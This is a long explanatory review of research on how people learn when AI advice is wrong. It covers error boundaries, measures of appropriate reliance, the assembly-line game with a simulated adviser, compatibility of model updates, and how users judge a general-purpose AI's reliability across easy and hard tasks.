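# How AI transparency and explanations help or mislead users about when an AI will be wrong

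## What an error boundary is, and how reliance on AI is measured

Doctors, judges and loan officers often see an AI system's recommendation before making the final decision. They can improve on the AI's recommendations only if they know, at least roughly, when those recommendations will be wrong. Designers have tried to give them that knowledge through training sessions, lists of known weaknesses, confidence scores, explanations and links to sources. Researchers have tested these aids on people and found that some help them catch errors, while others mainly persuade them to accept whatever the AI recommends.

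### A classifier that fails for one group of patients

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe a doctor who must decide whether to put a patient into a costly outpatient programme. A classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories, predicts whether the patient will soon be back in hospital and recommends for or against the programme. Suppose the classifier is always wrong about young patients with low blood pressure and right about everyone else. If the doctor knows this, she can use her own judgement for that group and follow the recommendation for all other patients. Otherwise, she will follow the bad recommendations too, or start to ignore good ones after seeing a few mistakes.

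The division between the patients the classifier gets right and those it gets wrong is its error boundary. Bansal and colleagues write h for the model, x for an input (here a patient's record) and h(x) for the recommendation, and define the error boundary as a function:

f : (x, h(x)) → {T, F}

The function gives T if the recommendation is the correct action for that input and F if it isn't. The user's mental model, m : x′ → {T, F}, is a guess at this function, and it marks the inputs on which the user trusts the AI to be right. The prime on the x shows that the doctor and the classifier have different information about the patient. She may know that he skips his medication, which no record shows, while the classifier's input may include test results she hasn't read. She has to infer the boundary from the features she can see, after a limited number of cases. Steyvers and Kumar (2024), in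 *Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, use "mental model" more broadly, for all of a person's beliefs about an AI and expectations of what working with it will bring. Here the term covers only the user's beliefs about when the AI will be right.

The error boundary is different from the decision boundary, which separates the patients for whom the classifier recommends the programme from those for whom it doesn't. Young patients with low blood pressure can fall on either side of the decision boundary. Anyone who can run the model can map its decision boundary by feeding it inputs and recording the outputs. To map the error boundary, they also need the correct answers, which nobody has when the decision is made.

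A person can know how a system works without knowing when it fails. Suppose a doctor learns every rule in a classifier, including how many points it assigns for age and blood pressure. She could then predict each recommendation without knowing which ones are wrong. A colleague who doesn't know the rules may have learned from a year of cases to double-check recommendations for young patients with low blood pressure. Knowing the rules can still help. If the classifier ignores something the doctor knows is important, she can suspect errors where it matters, but she needs her own medical knowledge to do so. Bansal and colleagues warned that an explanation may describe how a system works without helping the user understand when it fails.

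### Aids before use and aids with each answer

Some aids are given to users before they start work. A designer can describe the kinds of input the AI tends to get wrong, which is error-boundary disclosure, or train users in the AI's strengths and weaknesses, which researchers call onboarding. Both usually rely on failure patterns, which are verbal descriptions of groups of inputs the AI often gets wrong, such as "young patients with low blood pressure." These descriptions can also stay on the screen during the task.

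Other aids come with each answer: a confidence score, an explanation (highlighted words, a weight for each feature, or a written argument), or sources the user can read. People also learn without aids, by watching the AI make mistakes. Bansal and colleagues used a simulated assembly line to test which patterns of error people can learn this way.

A failure pattern covers a class of cases, so the doctor still has to notice that her patient belongs to it. A signal attached to the answer spares her that step, but it helps only if it looks different when the answer is wrong. A confidence score does so if it is generally higher for right answers than for wrong ones, which is a separate matter from whether 80% of the answers given at 80% confidence are right. If a written argument reads just as well for a bad recommendation as for a good one, it doesn't help her tell which one she has been given.

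### Four outcomes of a piece of advice

To find out whether an aid works, an experimenter has to count four outcomes, because the advice can be right or wrong and the user can accept or reject it.

| | The AI is right | The AI is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **User accepts** | Right decision | Wrong decision (over-reliance) |
| **User rejects** | Wrong decision (under-reliance) | Right decision |

Appropriate reliance is commonly defined as accepting an AI's advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. The table applies to yes/no tasks, where rejecting a wrong answer leaves only the right one. If a doctor is choosing among three diseases, she can reject a wrong diagnosis and still pick another wrong one.

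Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2023), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, work out how these outcomes add up to team accuracy, the share of final decisions that are correct. In a yes/no task it is the share of cases in which the user accepts right advice plus the share in which she rejects wrong advice. If the AI is right with frequency p, and users accept a fraction A of its right advice and a fraction W of its wrong advice, then

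team accuracy = p × A + (1 − p) × (1 − W)

Suppose an AI is right 75% of the time, and users accept 70% of its advice without knowing which parts to reject. Out of 100 cases, they accept 70% of the 75 right recommendations, which gives 52.5 correct decisions, and reject 30% of the 25 wrong ones, which gives another 7.5. Team accuracy is 60%. If a new feature makes the AI look more impressive and users accept 80% of all its advice, accuracy rises to 65% (60 plus 5 correct decisions). Users are no better at spotting errors, and they accept more wrong advice than before. If they instead accepted 80% of the right advice but only 60% of the wrong, accuracy would be 70% (60 plus 10), and the gain over 65% would come entirely from catching errors.

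| Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | All advice accepted | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 70% | 70% | 60% |
| 80% | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| 80% | 60% | 75% | 70% |
| 90% | 90% | 90% | 70% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 75% |

Users who blindly accept 90% of the AI's advice also reach 70% team accuracy, so that figure alone can't distinguish them from users who can spot some of the AI's errors. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026) criticize team accuracy for the same reason in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, and their experiment shows the problem in practice. Their 240 participants judged used-car prices with AI advice, and one way of showing the AI's reasoning made them accept more of the advice without making them better at finding its errors. Anyone who claims that an aid "improved reliance" therefore needs to specify whether users accepted more advice or got better at telling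 right advice from wrong.

The acceptance rate alone does not show whether users rely on an AI appropriately. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives the example of an AI that is right in 66.7% of cases and users who follow it in 66.7% of cases. The team is right every time if users overrule exactly the wrong answers, but only 33.3% of the time if every answer they overrule is right.

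The worked example also shows how hard it is to beat the AI. The users who accept 80% of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice reject 15 good recommendations to catch 10 bad ones, so they score five points below the AI alone. If they still rejected a fifth of the right advice, they would have to reject more than 60% of the wrong advice to exceed the AI's 75%. Researchers call it complementary performance when the team does better than both the person alone and the AI alone. Doing better than the person alone is often too easy a test. As Steyvers and Kumar point out, when the AI is more accurate than the people it advises, they can improve simply by always following it, and then it is unclear why they are needed, except for legal or ethical reasons.

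### Recording the user's own answer first

The four outcomes leave out what the user would have done without the AI. If the doctor goes along with a wrong recommendation, perhaps it misled her, or perhaps she would have made the same mistake unaided. An experiment that shows the advice together with the case cannot separate these. An answer-first design can: the participant answers, sees the advice, and then may revise. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on appropriate reliance and found answer-first designs in 20 of them. (Twenty of the 22 also recruited lay people, mostly crowd workers, and seven used a simulated AI, which is worth remembering when the question is what doctors would do.)

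Schoeffer and colleagues prefer experiments that show participants the AI's advice from the start. They argue that people outside the laboratory often don't decide independently before seeing the AI's decision, and that those who have committed to an answer may cling to it. Both points seem fair. Asking for an answer first may well make people look more stubborn than they would be at work, but of the two designs, only this one lets researchers see whether the advice changed anyone's answer.

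Max Schemmer and colleagues proposed two measures for such designs in 2023, and *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) gives the formulas. Both measures exclude cases where the participant's first answer matches the advice, because it is impossible to tell whether the participant relied on the AI in those cases.

- Relative AI reliance (RAIR) covers the cases in which the first answer was wrong and the advice right. It is the share of them in which the participant switched to the AI's answer.
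- Relative self-reliance (RSR) covers the cases in which the first answer was right and the advice wrong. It is the share of them in which the participant stood firm.

A perfect user would score 1 on both RAIR and RSR. Suppose the 75% AI advises a user who would get 65 of 100 yes/no cases right alone. They are both right on 50 cases and both wrong on 10. They disagree on the other 40, where the AI is right in 25 and the user in 15. The user keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. When they disagree, she switches in 20 of the 25 cases where the AI is right, so her RAIR is 20/25, or 0.80. She also switches in 10 of the 15 cases where she was right and keeps her answer in the other 5, so her RSR is 5/15, or 0.33. Team accuracy is 50 + 20 + 5 = 75%, the same as the AI's accuracy alone.

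The user's over-reliance rate depends on the formula, even though her behavior is the same. By the table of four outcomes, it is 80%, because she accepted 20 of the 25 wrong recommendations. If we count only the 15 of those cases in which her initial answer was right, it is 67%, because she switched to the AI's answer in 10 of them. A formula in the appendix of Raees and Papangelis divides those 10 cases by all 40 disagreements, which gives 25%. An over-reliance rate means very little without its formula, and the field has not settled on one. Of the 22 experiments in the review, ten counted in the traditional way, ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues, and two used a third method.

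RAIR and RSR also need to be read together. In an experiment by von Felten and colleagues, 46 people in the UK diagnosed fictitious patients with a common cold, influenza or dengue fever, with advice from two small machine-learning models in turn. One model was trained on balanced data and the other on data in which about nine cases in ten were dengue. The researchers chose the cases so that each model was right exactly half the time. Average RSR was 0.75 with the skewed model and 0.58 with the balanced one, while average RAIR was 0.12 and 0.55. Participants rejected nearly all of the skewed model's advice, including advice that would have corrected their own mistakes, so the higher RSR doesn't show that they were better at spotting errors. They had read beforehand that dengue was very rare in Europe, which gave them a reasonable basis for rejecting repeated dengue diagnoses.

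Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, have a deeper objection to the usual definitions. A doctor who follows advice that has a 95% chance of being right, and happens to hit the unlucky case, made a sensible choice, yet the standard count records it as over-reliance. They propose to measure reliance as the probability that the user takes the AI's answer when it differs from her own, and to compare her score with that of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same information. The shortfall then splits into two parts:

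reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) / Δ

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) / Δ

B is the user's actual score. R is the best score anyone could reach by choosing between the two answers case by case, and Rᵐ is the best score for someone who must follow the AI exactly as often as the user does. Δ is R minus the higher of the scores that the AI and the human would get alone, and dividing the losses by Δ puts them on a common scale. In the example, someone who always knew which answer was right would follow the AI in 25 of the 40 disagreements and score 90. The user followed it in 30, and the best possible score while following it 30 times is 85. She scored 75. The better of the AI and the human alone would also score 75, so Δ is 90 − 75 = 15. Her reliance loss, from following the AI too often, is therefore 5/15, and her discrimination loss, from following it in the wrong cases, is 10/15, or two thirds of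 the total.

Guo and colleagues found a more lopsided version of this in real data when they reanalysed a 2021 experiment by Bansal, Wu and others that used law-school admission questions. Participants followed the AI more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Nearly all the loss came from poor discrimination. If that holds more widely, an aid that only raises or lowers trust will do little good, and users need help telling cases apart. The discrimination loss may be overstated, because the main calculation assumes an ideal decision-maker who knows more than anyone could have known, but Guo and colleagues reached the same conclusions with a more conservative estimate.

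### Why trust questionnaires cannot replace behaviour

Trust is an attitude towards the system as a whole, while reliance is what a person does with a particular recommendation. Asking people how far they trust the AI is therefore not a measure of reliance, though it would be much easier than observing what they do. Schoeffer and colleagues stress that trust is neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance, because time pressure, perceived risk and self-confidence also affect what people do. For example, a doctor may follow a system she distrusts because she is rushed, or overrule one she trusts because she is confident in her own judgment.

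*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said in a questionnaire that they relied on the AI and their tendency to follow its advice. The self-reports therefore accounted for only about 18% of the variation in behaviour. Even a perfect correlation would only have shown how much advice people followed, not whether they followed the right advice.

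A single trust score also can't show whether someone knows an AI's error boundary. The doctor with the readmission classifier should trust it a great deal for most patients and hardly at all for young ones with low blood pressure. If she does, her average score could match that of a colleague who moderately trusts every recommendation and doesn't know where the errors are.

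## The assembly-line game: which error patterns people can learn

Bansal and colleagues' 2019 experiment used a web game to test which error boundaries people can learn just by watching an AI make mistakes. Players decided whether each object on an assembly line was defective. A simulated adviser, Marvin, recommended an answer. Players could accept it or press a "compute" button, which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. Accepting earned 4 cents if Marvin was right and lost 16 cents if Marvin was wrong. Players saw the payoff after each choice.

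The researchers set a rule for when Marvin would be wrong, such as about every red square. They assigned the defects at random, so nobody could get better at inspecting the objects. The only way to earn a high score was to learn which objects Marvin got wrong.

Each condition had 25 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, who earned about $20 an hour on average. To exclude people who weren't really trying, the researchers dropped the lowest-scoring quarter, leaving about 19 per condition.

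### When accepting the advice pays

The payoffs determine the best way to play. If Marvin is right about a certain kind of object with probability p, accepting its answer earns on average

4p − 16(1 − p) = 20p − 16 cents

This is positive only if p is above 0.8. The best policy is to accept Marvin's answer on the kinds of object where it is right more than 80% of the time, and to compute the rest. If Marvin is right about 75% of blue squares, the player should still override it on blue squares, even though most of the answers she rejects will be right. If Marvin is right 80% of the time overall, a player who hasn't found any pattern breaks even whether she always accepts or always computes.

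### Short rules, extra features and noise

Bansal and colleagues varied two properties of the error boundary, parsimony and stochasticity, and one property of the task, dimensionality.

A parsimonious boundary has a short description. "Marvin is wrong about red squares" covers one group of objects, defined by two conditions, colour and shape. "Marvin is wrong about red squares and about small circles" covers two groups, so it is less parsimonious. Players scored higher when the boundary had only one group. Because some features are more noticeable than others, the researchers gave different players equivalent rules, such as blue circles in place of red squares.

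Adding conditions within a single group had the opposite effect. With the number of visible features held fixed, scores rose, which Bansal and colleagues attribute to the errors becoming more specific. This result fits poorly with their advice to build systems with parsimonious boundaries, because they define a rule with more conditions as less parsimonious. A longer rule also covers fewer objects. If there are two sizes and two shapes in equal numbers, "small" covers half of all objects and "small circles" only a quarter. Players may therefore have scored higher just because there were fewer errors to avoid. The evidence for keeping the number of separate groups small is more convincing than the evidence for keeping rules short.

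Task dimensionality is the number of features that describe each object. The rule "small circles" stays the same whether objects have three features or ten, but the player has more possible rules to consider with ten. If each feature has two possible values, there are 12 two-condition rules with three features and 180 with ten. Scores generally fell as the researchers added visible features. They advise designers to remove irrelevant features and to weigh how much each additional feature improves the model's accuracy against how much it harms users' mental models.

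Stochasticity is noise in the error boundary. If Marvin is wrong about 85% of small circles and right about everything else, a player who knows the rule still can't be sure about the next small circle. The boundary would be non-stochastic if Marvin were wrong about all of them. Bansal and colleagues give three reasons to expect such noise in real systems. Developers may choose a simpler model that gets some borderline cases wrong. The user may not see the feature that separates the failures from the successes, as when two patients with different records look alike to the doctor. And some outcomes are hard to predict from any data the model has.

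### The player who blamed small red circles

Bansal and colleagues traced one player's choices through a game with three visible features, in which Marvin was wrong about small circles of every colour. After losing 16 cents on a small red circle, she began to override Marvin on small red circles. She kept accepting its answers about small blue circles and lost money several times before overriding those too. She then made a mistake on another small red circle. She began treating all small circles alike only after that mistake, and she played perfectly from then on. Most of her mistakes came before round 45.

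Her first guess was over-fitted, meaning that it covered too few of Marvin's errors. It could also have been over-general, such as "Marvin is wrong about everything small." An over-fitted rule costs the player 16 cents each time she accepts an error it missed. An over-general rule costs her only 4 cents in lost earnings each time she computes an answer she could have accepted. A cautious player should therefore start with a broad suspicion and narrow it, but this player did the reverse. Her mistakes were at least easy to notice because they showed up as losses, whereas someone who overrides too much never sees a loss.

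This is only one player, but on average the gap between what players earned and the most they could have earned also shrank over the rounds. Bansal reports in his dissertation, *Three Maxims for Developing Human-Centered AI for Decision Making* (2021), that players with a wrong or uncertain picture of Marvin's errors scored lowest. Bansal and colleagues suggest that an on-screen scratchpad summarising past errors could help users cope with more complex boundaries. Someone could also have told this player about small circles, and in later experiments researchers tried teaching people failure patterns before they started.

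### Errors inside and outside the failure region

Bansal and colleagues tested four levels of noise. In three conditions, Marvin was always right outside the failure region (the objects covered by the rule) and wrong on 100%, 85% or 70% of the objects inside it. In the fourth, Marvin was wrong on 85% of the objects inside and 15% of those outside. The last two columns below apply the payoff formula to each condition.

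| Errors outside the region | Errors inside the region | Average payoff for accepting outside | Average payoff for accepting inside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | +4 cents | −16 cents |
| 0% | 85% | +4 cents | −13 cents |
| 0% | 70% | +4 cents | −10 cents |
| 15% | 85% | +1 cent | −13 cents |

In every row, the best policy is to accept outside the region and compute inside it. In the first three conditions, the share of players who made the best choice rose over time and reached 100%. When errors fell on both sides, the share stayed close to 50%.

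Bansal and colleagues conclude that players found it hard to learn the boundary when errors occurred on both sides. This is plausible, because every loss helps a player work out the rule only if all the errors fall inside the region. If some fall outside it, some losses are due to chance, and a player who doesn't know this will try to fit them into a pattern. After losing on a large red square, for example, she could start looking for a rule about red objects that doesn't exist.

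But the payoffs also gave players much less reason to use the rule once they had found it. In 20 acceptances outside the region, a player would typically win 4 cents 17 times and lose 16 cents three times, for a total gain of 20 cents, compared with 80 cents in the other conditions. A player who dislikes losing money might reasonably compute everything and give up the average gain of 1 cent per object.

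Even a player who knew the rule could easily have decided that it wasn't worth using. If she accepted Marvin's answers on 50 objects outside the region and kept a perfect tally, about one time in five she would see ten or more errors and earn nothing or lose money. The experiment can't distinguish people who never found the rule from people who found it but saw little point in acting on it. A smaller penalty would help. If a wrong acceptance cost only 4 cents, accepting outside the region would earn 2.8 cents on average, and the payoffs would be a less likely explanation for players who still hovered around 50%.

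Bad luck in individual rounds doesn't explain the result either. Even if we judged each choice by whether Marvin turned out to be right, someone who always followed the best policy would choose correctly in 85% of rounds.

Interpreting the total scores requires more caution. According to Bansal, they fell as errors became noisier, and fell much further when errors occurred both inside and outside the failure region. Much of that extra drop was unavoidable. If the failure region covers a fifth of the objects, even a perfect player's earnings fall from 320 cents per 100 objects when all the errors are inside it to 80 cents in the condition where errors also occur outside it.

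Noise inside the region also seems to have made players more wary. Bansal and colleagues point to rounds in the 70% condition in which Marvin was right but fewer than half of the players accepted its answer, and they interpret this as difficulty trusting Marvin. But if those objects lay inside the failure region, overriding was the better choice, because accepting there loses 10 cents on average. Counting those overrides as failures of trust would mean judging a sensible decision by its unlucky outcome, which is what Guo, Wu and others object to in the usual definition of over-reliance.

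Of the four conditions, the one with errors on both sides is the most relevant to designing a real system. A medical classifier that fails often on young patients with low blood pressure will almost certainly make some mistakes on other patients too. Players coped well when Marvin was sometimes right inside the failure region, as long as they could rely on it everywhere else. Bansal and colleagues recommend that developers choose the model with less noisy errors when two are about equally accurate, and sometimes accept slightly lower accuracy to get less noisy errors. The game supports that advice in principle, but it doesn't show how much accuracy is worth giving up.

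### Updates that move the errors

What users have learned about where a system fails can mislead them when its developer replaces it. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019) studied this problem with the same game in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*. A shorter workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), gives the example of a doctor whose readmission classifier is 95% accurate. After a year she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a classifier that is 98% accurate but makes errors on elderly patients. The doctor may still trust it on those patients and accept mistakes that the old one didn't make.

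Players worked with Marvin for 150 rounds, and after 75 rounds the researchers raised its accuracy from 80% to 85%. For one group, the error boundary stayed the same. For another, it shrank, for example from all blue squares to only small blue squares, so players could still trust Marvin wherever they had learned to. For a third group, the update introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right. This group scored lower than players who received no update, because they had to relearn the boundary. The update that only removed errors raised scores.

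The payoffs help explain why a five-point gain in accuracy could do so much harm. The table below shows the earnings over 100 objects, assuming that the boundary is noise-free and that the incompatible update puts all of Marvin's errors in new places.

| | Player still follows the old rule | Player has learned the new rule |
|---|---|---|
| No update, 80% accuracy | 320 cents | (no new rule) |
| Compatible update, 85% accuracy | 320 cents | 340 cents |
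| Incompatible update, 85% accuracy | 20 cents | 340 cents |

With the incompatible update, a player who keeps to the old rule accepts 65 right answers and 15 wrong ones, so she earns 260 cents and loses 240. Once she has learned the new rule, she earns only 20 cents more with the more accurate Marvin than with the old one. Until then, she can earn up to 300 cents less. This result depends on the 16-cent penalty for accepting a wrong answer. With a smaller penalty, the more accurate model would make up for the initial loss sooner.

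Software engineers call an update backward compatible if older programs still work with it. By analogy, Bansal and colleagues call an update to a model compatible if the new model is right wherever the old one was. They measure how close an update comes to this with a score:

compatibility = cases both models get right / cases the old model gets right

A score of 1 means that the update introduces no new errors. A narrower version of the score covers only the cases in which a particular user trusts the AI. The doctor's example shows why this version matters. The new classifier makes two errors per 100 patients, so even if both are new, it still gets 93 of the 95 patients that the old one got right, and its compatibility is at least about 0.98. But both errors could be on elderly patients, whom the doctor has stopped checking.

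To see how models change in practice, the researchers trained classifiers to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and loan defaults. They trained the first version of each on 200 examples and the second on 5,000. In all six comparisons (two kinds of model on three datasets), the second version ranked cases by risk better, but compatibility was only 0.40 to 0.76. The lowest score came from one of the models for hospital deaths, which got wrong 60% of the cases its predecessor had got right. These figures may exaggerate the problem for ordinary updates, since few developers start from 200 examples. Better ranking also doesn't guarantee more correct answers. With a compatibility of 0.40, the new model can be more accurate only if the old one was right in fewer than 62.5% of cases.

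Bansal and colleagues propose to discourage new errors during training. A training program normally adjusts a model to reduce its loss L, a number that grows as the model gives less probability to the correct answer. They add a penalty:

new loss = L + λ × D

D is the new model's loss on the examples that the old model got right, and zero on all others. In effect, those examples count 1 + λ times as much as the rest. A higher λ leads to fewer new errors but leaves the model less room to improve elsewhere. In tests on the three datasets, the researchers could raise compatibility substantially with only a small drop in performance, but the drop grew as they raised it further. They also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's predicted probabilities. This worked less well because the old model was less accurate and its probabilities were less reliable.

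Nobody made decisions with the retrained classifiers in these tests, so the case for the penalty combines two findings, that players in the game did badly when errors moved and that the penalty keeps errors from moving. Martinez, Gal and colleagues (2020), in *Personalization in Human-AI Teams*, add that an update can improve a system's performance and still hurt individual users. They try to use personalisation to get a better trade-off between compatibility and accuracy.

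Developers could instead tell users what has changed. Bansal and colleagues doubt this would always work, because updates may come too often to retrain users each time, and the changes may be too many or too complicated to summarise in words.

### From coloured shapes to harder tasks

The game was designed to isolate one skill, but real decisions involve others. Marvin's players had a button that always gave the right answer. A doctor who suspects that a recommendation is wrong has to rely on her own judgement, and knowing the error boundary won't help if she is also bad at diagnosing those patients. Unlike the players, though, she may recognise a bad recommendation because it makes no medical sense, without having seen the classifier fail on such a patient.

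Dropping the lowest-scoring quarter of workers is harder to defend as neutral data cleaning. A low score could mean that a worker clicked at random, but it could also mean that they tried to learn the boundary and failed. The results therefore probably overstate how well people learn, and those near 50% are even more discouraging because they come from the highest-scoring three quarters.

*Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (Druce, Niehaus and colleagues, 2021) suggests that short rules are much harder to find in a more complex setting. Participants with 50 to 100 hours of practice at the strategy game StarCraft II defended a base with two groups of marines, and could hand one group over to an AI. The researchers rigged the AI to fail in about a third of the enemy waves. One rule made it stop attacking whenever an enemy was in the bottom left quadrant and the player had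 an odd number of marines.

By the standards of the assembly-line game, this rule should be fairly easy to learn. It has one group, two conditions and no noise. Yet Druce and colleagues found no evidence that participants' mental models or results improved significantly when they played with the AI without explanations. Both improved once the participants had seen explanations of its actions, and some then positioned their own units to draw enemies out of the bad quadrant. (The explanations came after the unexplained rounds, so extra practice may account for part of the improvement.)

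The difference is probably in which features people think to check. In the assembly-line game, the objects had a handful of visible features, such as colour, shape and size, and the rule had to involve some of them. In the middle of a battle, few people would wonder whether the number of marines was odd or even. A rule that is short to write down can still be very hard to find if users have no reason to consider the features in it.

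The StarCraft players also arrived with firm ideas about how AI behaves, drawn from commercial games whose makers carefully tune the computer-controlled characters. After a few failures, several participants called the AI terrible and were reluctant to use it. Others described it as if it were a person who got overwhelmed or was scared of the big enemies. Some understood the correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Players of the assembly-line game had little reason to expect anything in particular of Marvin, so they had fewer wrong ideas to give up.

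Few studies compare error patterns directly, according to *Navigating AI Errors*, published online in July 2026 in the proceedings of the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society's annual meeting. Two other 2026 papers bear more on how much people rely on an aid than on whether they know which answers to reject. *The Influence of Exposure and Error Type on Estimates of Automation Reliability* examines how well users estimate a decision aid's reliability as they see more of it and as its errors become easier or harder to notice. *Automation Error Bias, Trust, and Dependence Behaviors* examines how biases in an aid's errors affect people's trust in it and dependence on it when they try to avoid simulated drone collisions.

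Marvin also did only one task. People who see a general-purpose AI fail at one task have to guess how well it will do others, and its mistakes may mislead them about where else it will fail.

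## Watching a general-purpose AI fail: what people infer about new tasks

Difficulty is a good guide to how a person will do at a new task. An accountant who can restructure a company's debt can also add up a column of figures. Difficulty can be a poor guide for language models, because some that could summarise huge amounts of text and write in dozens of languages have miscounted the letters in common words. Researchers call this uneven ability a jagged frontier.

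A user who predicts an AI's performance from how hard a task seems may see it solve a hard problem and then trust it with an easy one that it gets wrong, or see it fail at something trivial and stop using it for work it does well.

### Bidding for a tool that makes mistakes

In *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026) tested whether errors on easy tasks reduce people's reliance on an AI more than errors on hard ones. Their 577 US participants watched an AI tool attempt ten diagrams, ranging from a chain of three boxes to seven boxes with a fork. The researchers planted one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. Participants then looked at eight new diagrams and bid for the chance to have the tool draw each one from a description they would write. They earned 50 cents if the tool succeeded.

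The bidding rules, known as the Becker–DeGroot–Marschak method, make it costly to bid anything other than what the chance is worth. For each diagram a computer draws a random price. If the bid is at least that high, the participant pays the price (not the bid) and uses the tool. Otherwise she keeps her money. Suppose she thinks the tool has a 60% chance of success, which makes the opportunity worth 30 cents to her. If she bids 40 cents, she may have to pay 35 for it. If she bids 20, she may miss the chance to buy it for 25. Her best bid is exactly 30 cents, and in general

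best bid = 50 cents × believed chance of success

Dividing the average bids by 50 cents gives a rough idea of what each group believed.

| Errors in ten diagrams | Success rate seen | Mean bid | Implied belief in success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | $0.27 | 54% |
| 3 | 70% | $0.24 | 48% |
| 5 | 50% | $0.21 | 42% |

The values in the last column are probably too low. People who dislike gambling bid less than the chance is worth to them, and some participants may have doubted their own descriptions more than the tool. But the implied belief fell by only 12 points between the top and bottom rows, even though the success rate that participants saw fell by 40.

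Whether the errors were on easy or hard diagrams made even less difference. The mean bid was $0.23 after errors on easy diagrams and $0.25 after errors on hard ones, which was not a significant difference (p = 0.161). Anthis and colleagues had predicted a clear penalty for easy-task errors. Their result doesn't rule out a modest one, because the standard error was about 1 cent and a true difference of 3 cents would still fit the data. Two extra errors lowered bids by about that much. They had planned the sample to detect differences of about 5 cents.

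Two other results also suggested a penalty for easy-task errors. These errors made participants' answers to questions such as whether AI increases their productivity less favorable than hard-task errors did (one-sided p = 0.036). And people who rarely or never read or watch anything about AI bid less after five easy-task errors than after five hard-task errors. The second result comes from an exploratory analysis, so it needs to be replicated.

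To explain why the overall difference was so small, Anthis and colleagues distinguish between two properties of a frontier. It is aligned if the AI fails where the user would expect it to, and clear if the user is confident about where it fails. A pocket calculator is very unlike a person, since it is good at arithmetic but can't hold a conversation, yet its limits are clear. In the experiment, errors on simple diagrams went against expectations but were about as easy to notice as errors on complex ones. If people mainly care about clarity, the two groups should bid about the same. Anthis and colleagues suggest testing this by making errors random or dependent on something hard to notice, such as unusual characters in the labels. They expect unclear patterns to reduce reliance more than unexpected ones.

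This is a reasonable hypothesis, but an average bid, like a single trust score, can't show whether participants had learned where the tool fails. Two of the eight new diagrams were easier, four were medium and two were harder, so someone who bid low on the easier ones and high on the harder ones could have the same average as someone who did the opposite. A better measure would be the gap between each participant's bids on the easier and harder diagrams. During the demonstration, participants also guessed whether the tool would succeed on each diagram and earned 10 cents for each correct guess. Those guesses come closer than the average bids to testing whether participants knew where the tool fails, but the researchers included them to keep people engaged and tested their hypotheses on the bids.

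### Why an easy failure looks worse

Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, asked people directly what they believed. They start from how people judge one another. Suppose a strong student gets 98% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones right, while a weak student gets 80% and 20%. The weak student is ten times as likely as the strong one to fail an easy problem (20% against 2%), but only twice as likely to fail a hard one (80% against 40%). Failing an easy problem is therefore strong evidence of low ability. Similarly, solving a hard problem is better evidence of high ability than solving an easy one.

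The inference works if both students find the same problems hard. Dreyfuss and Raux propose that people apply it to AI as well, using human difficulty as a stand-in for whatever the AI finds difficult:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

Human projection means judging how difficult a task is for an AI by how difficult it is for people. The parameter λ measures how much a user does this. At λ = 1, she assumes that the AI has trouble with exactly the tasks people have trouble with, and at λ = 0, she knows the AI's actual weaknesses.

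In August 2023, ChatGPT 3.5 answered 414 school mathematics problems and got 82% right. Its success on a problem was almost unrelated to how many people got that problem wrong. But when 911 participants estimated how likely it was to answer correctly, their average estimate fell from about 90% on the problems people found easiest to about 65% on the hardest, so they overestimated ChatGPT on easy problems and underestimated it on hard ones.

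Participants then saw ChatGPT succeed or fail on one problem and revised their prediction for a second, which was always hard. The researchers estimated that failing an easy problem lowered that prediction by about 5 percentage points more than failing a hard one, and that solving a hard problem raised it by about 13 points more than solving an easy one. So projection affected how people interpreted successes more than how they interpreted failures.

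These results conflict less with the bidding experiment than they seem to. A drop of 5 percentage points would lower a bid for a 50-cent prize by 2.5 cents, an effect that Anthis and colleagues couldn't rule out. Dreyfuss and Raux also probably used a larger contrast in difficulty, since they compared problems that about 9% of people got wrong with problems that 77% got wrong. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) also found that difficulty had a smaller effect than the error itself. Participants rated an AI that had to spot people near railway tracks. A miss lowered its rating by about 30 points even when the person was barely visible, and by about 12 more when the person was easy to see.

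Dreyfuss and Raux caution that ChatGPT 3.5 was an old model and that its flat performance is not a general fact about AI. If a newer model does worse on the problems that people find hard, users who project will predict its performance roughly correctly. The experiment shows that people project, but how far this misleads them depends on the model.

### When the AI is better at one thing and worse at another

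If the AI beats people at hard problems, a user who projects fully concludes that it is more able and must beat them at easy problems too. Dreyfuss and Raux prove that, in their model, such a user ends up giving the AI either both kinds of task or neither.

In an August 2024 experiment, participants assigned 60 maths problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and saw after each whether their choice had succeeded. Humans got 78% of the grade-school problems and 23% of the high-school problems right, while the AI got 66% of both types right. Participants then chose who would solve ten more problems of each type.

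| Final choice | Expected right answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Human for grade-school problems, AI for high-school problems | 14.4 |
| AI for everything | 13.2 |
| Human for everything | 10.1 |

The researchers presented the AI to 59 participants as "Morgan", with a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing. They presented it to another 58 as a "black box", described without reference to a person. In the Morgan group, 34% gave everything to the AI and 55% chose the best split, compared with 15% and 73% in the black-box group.

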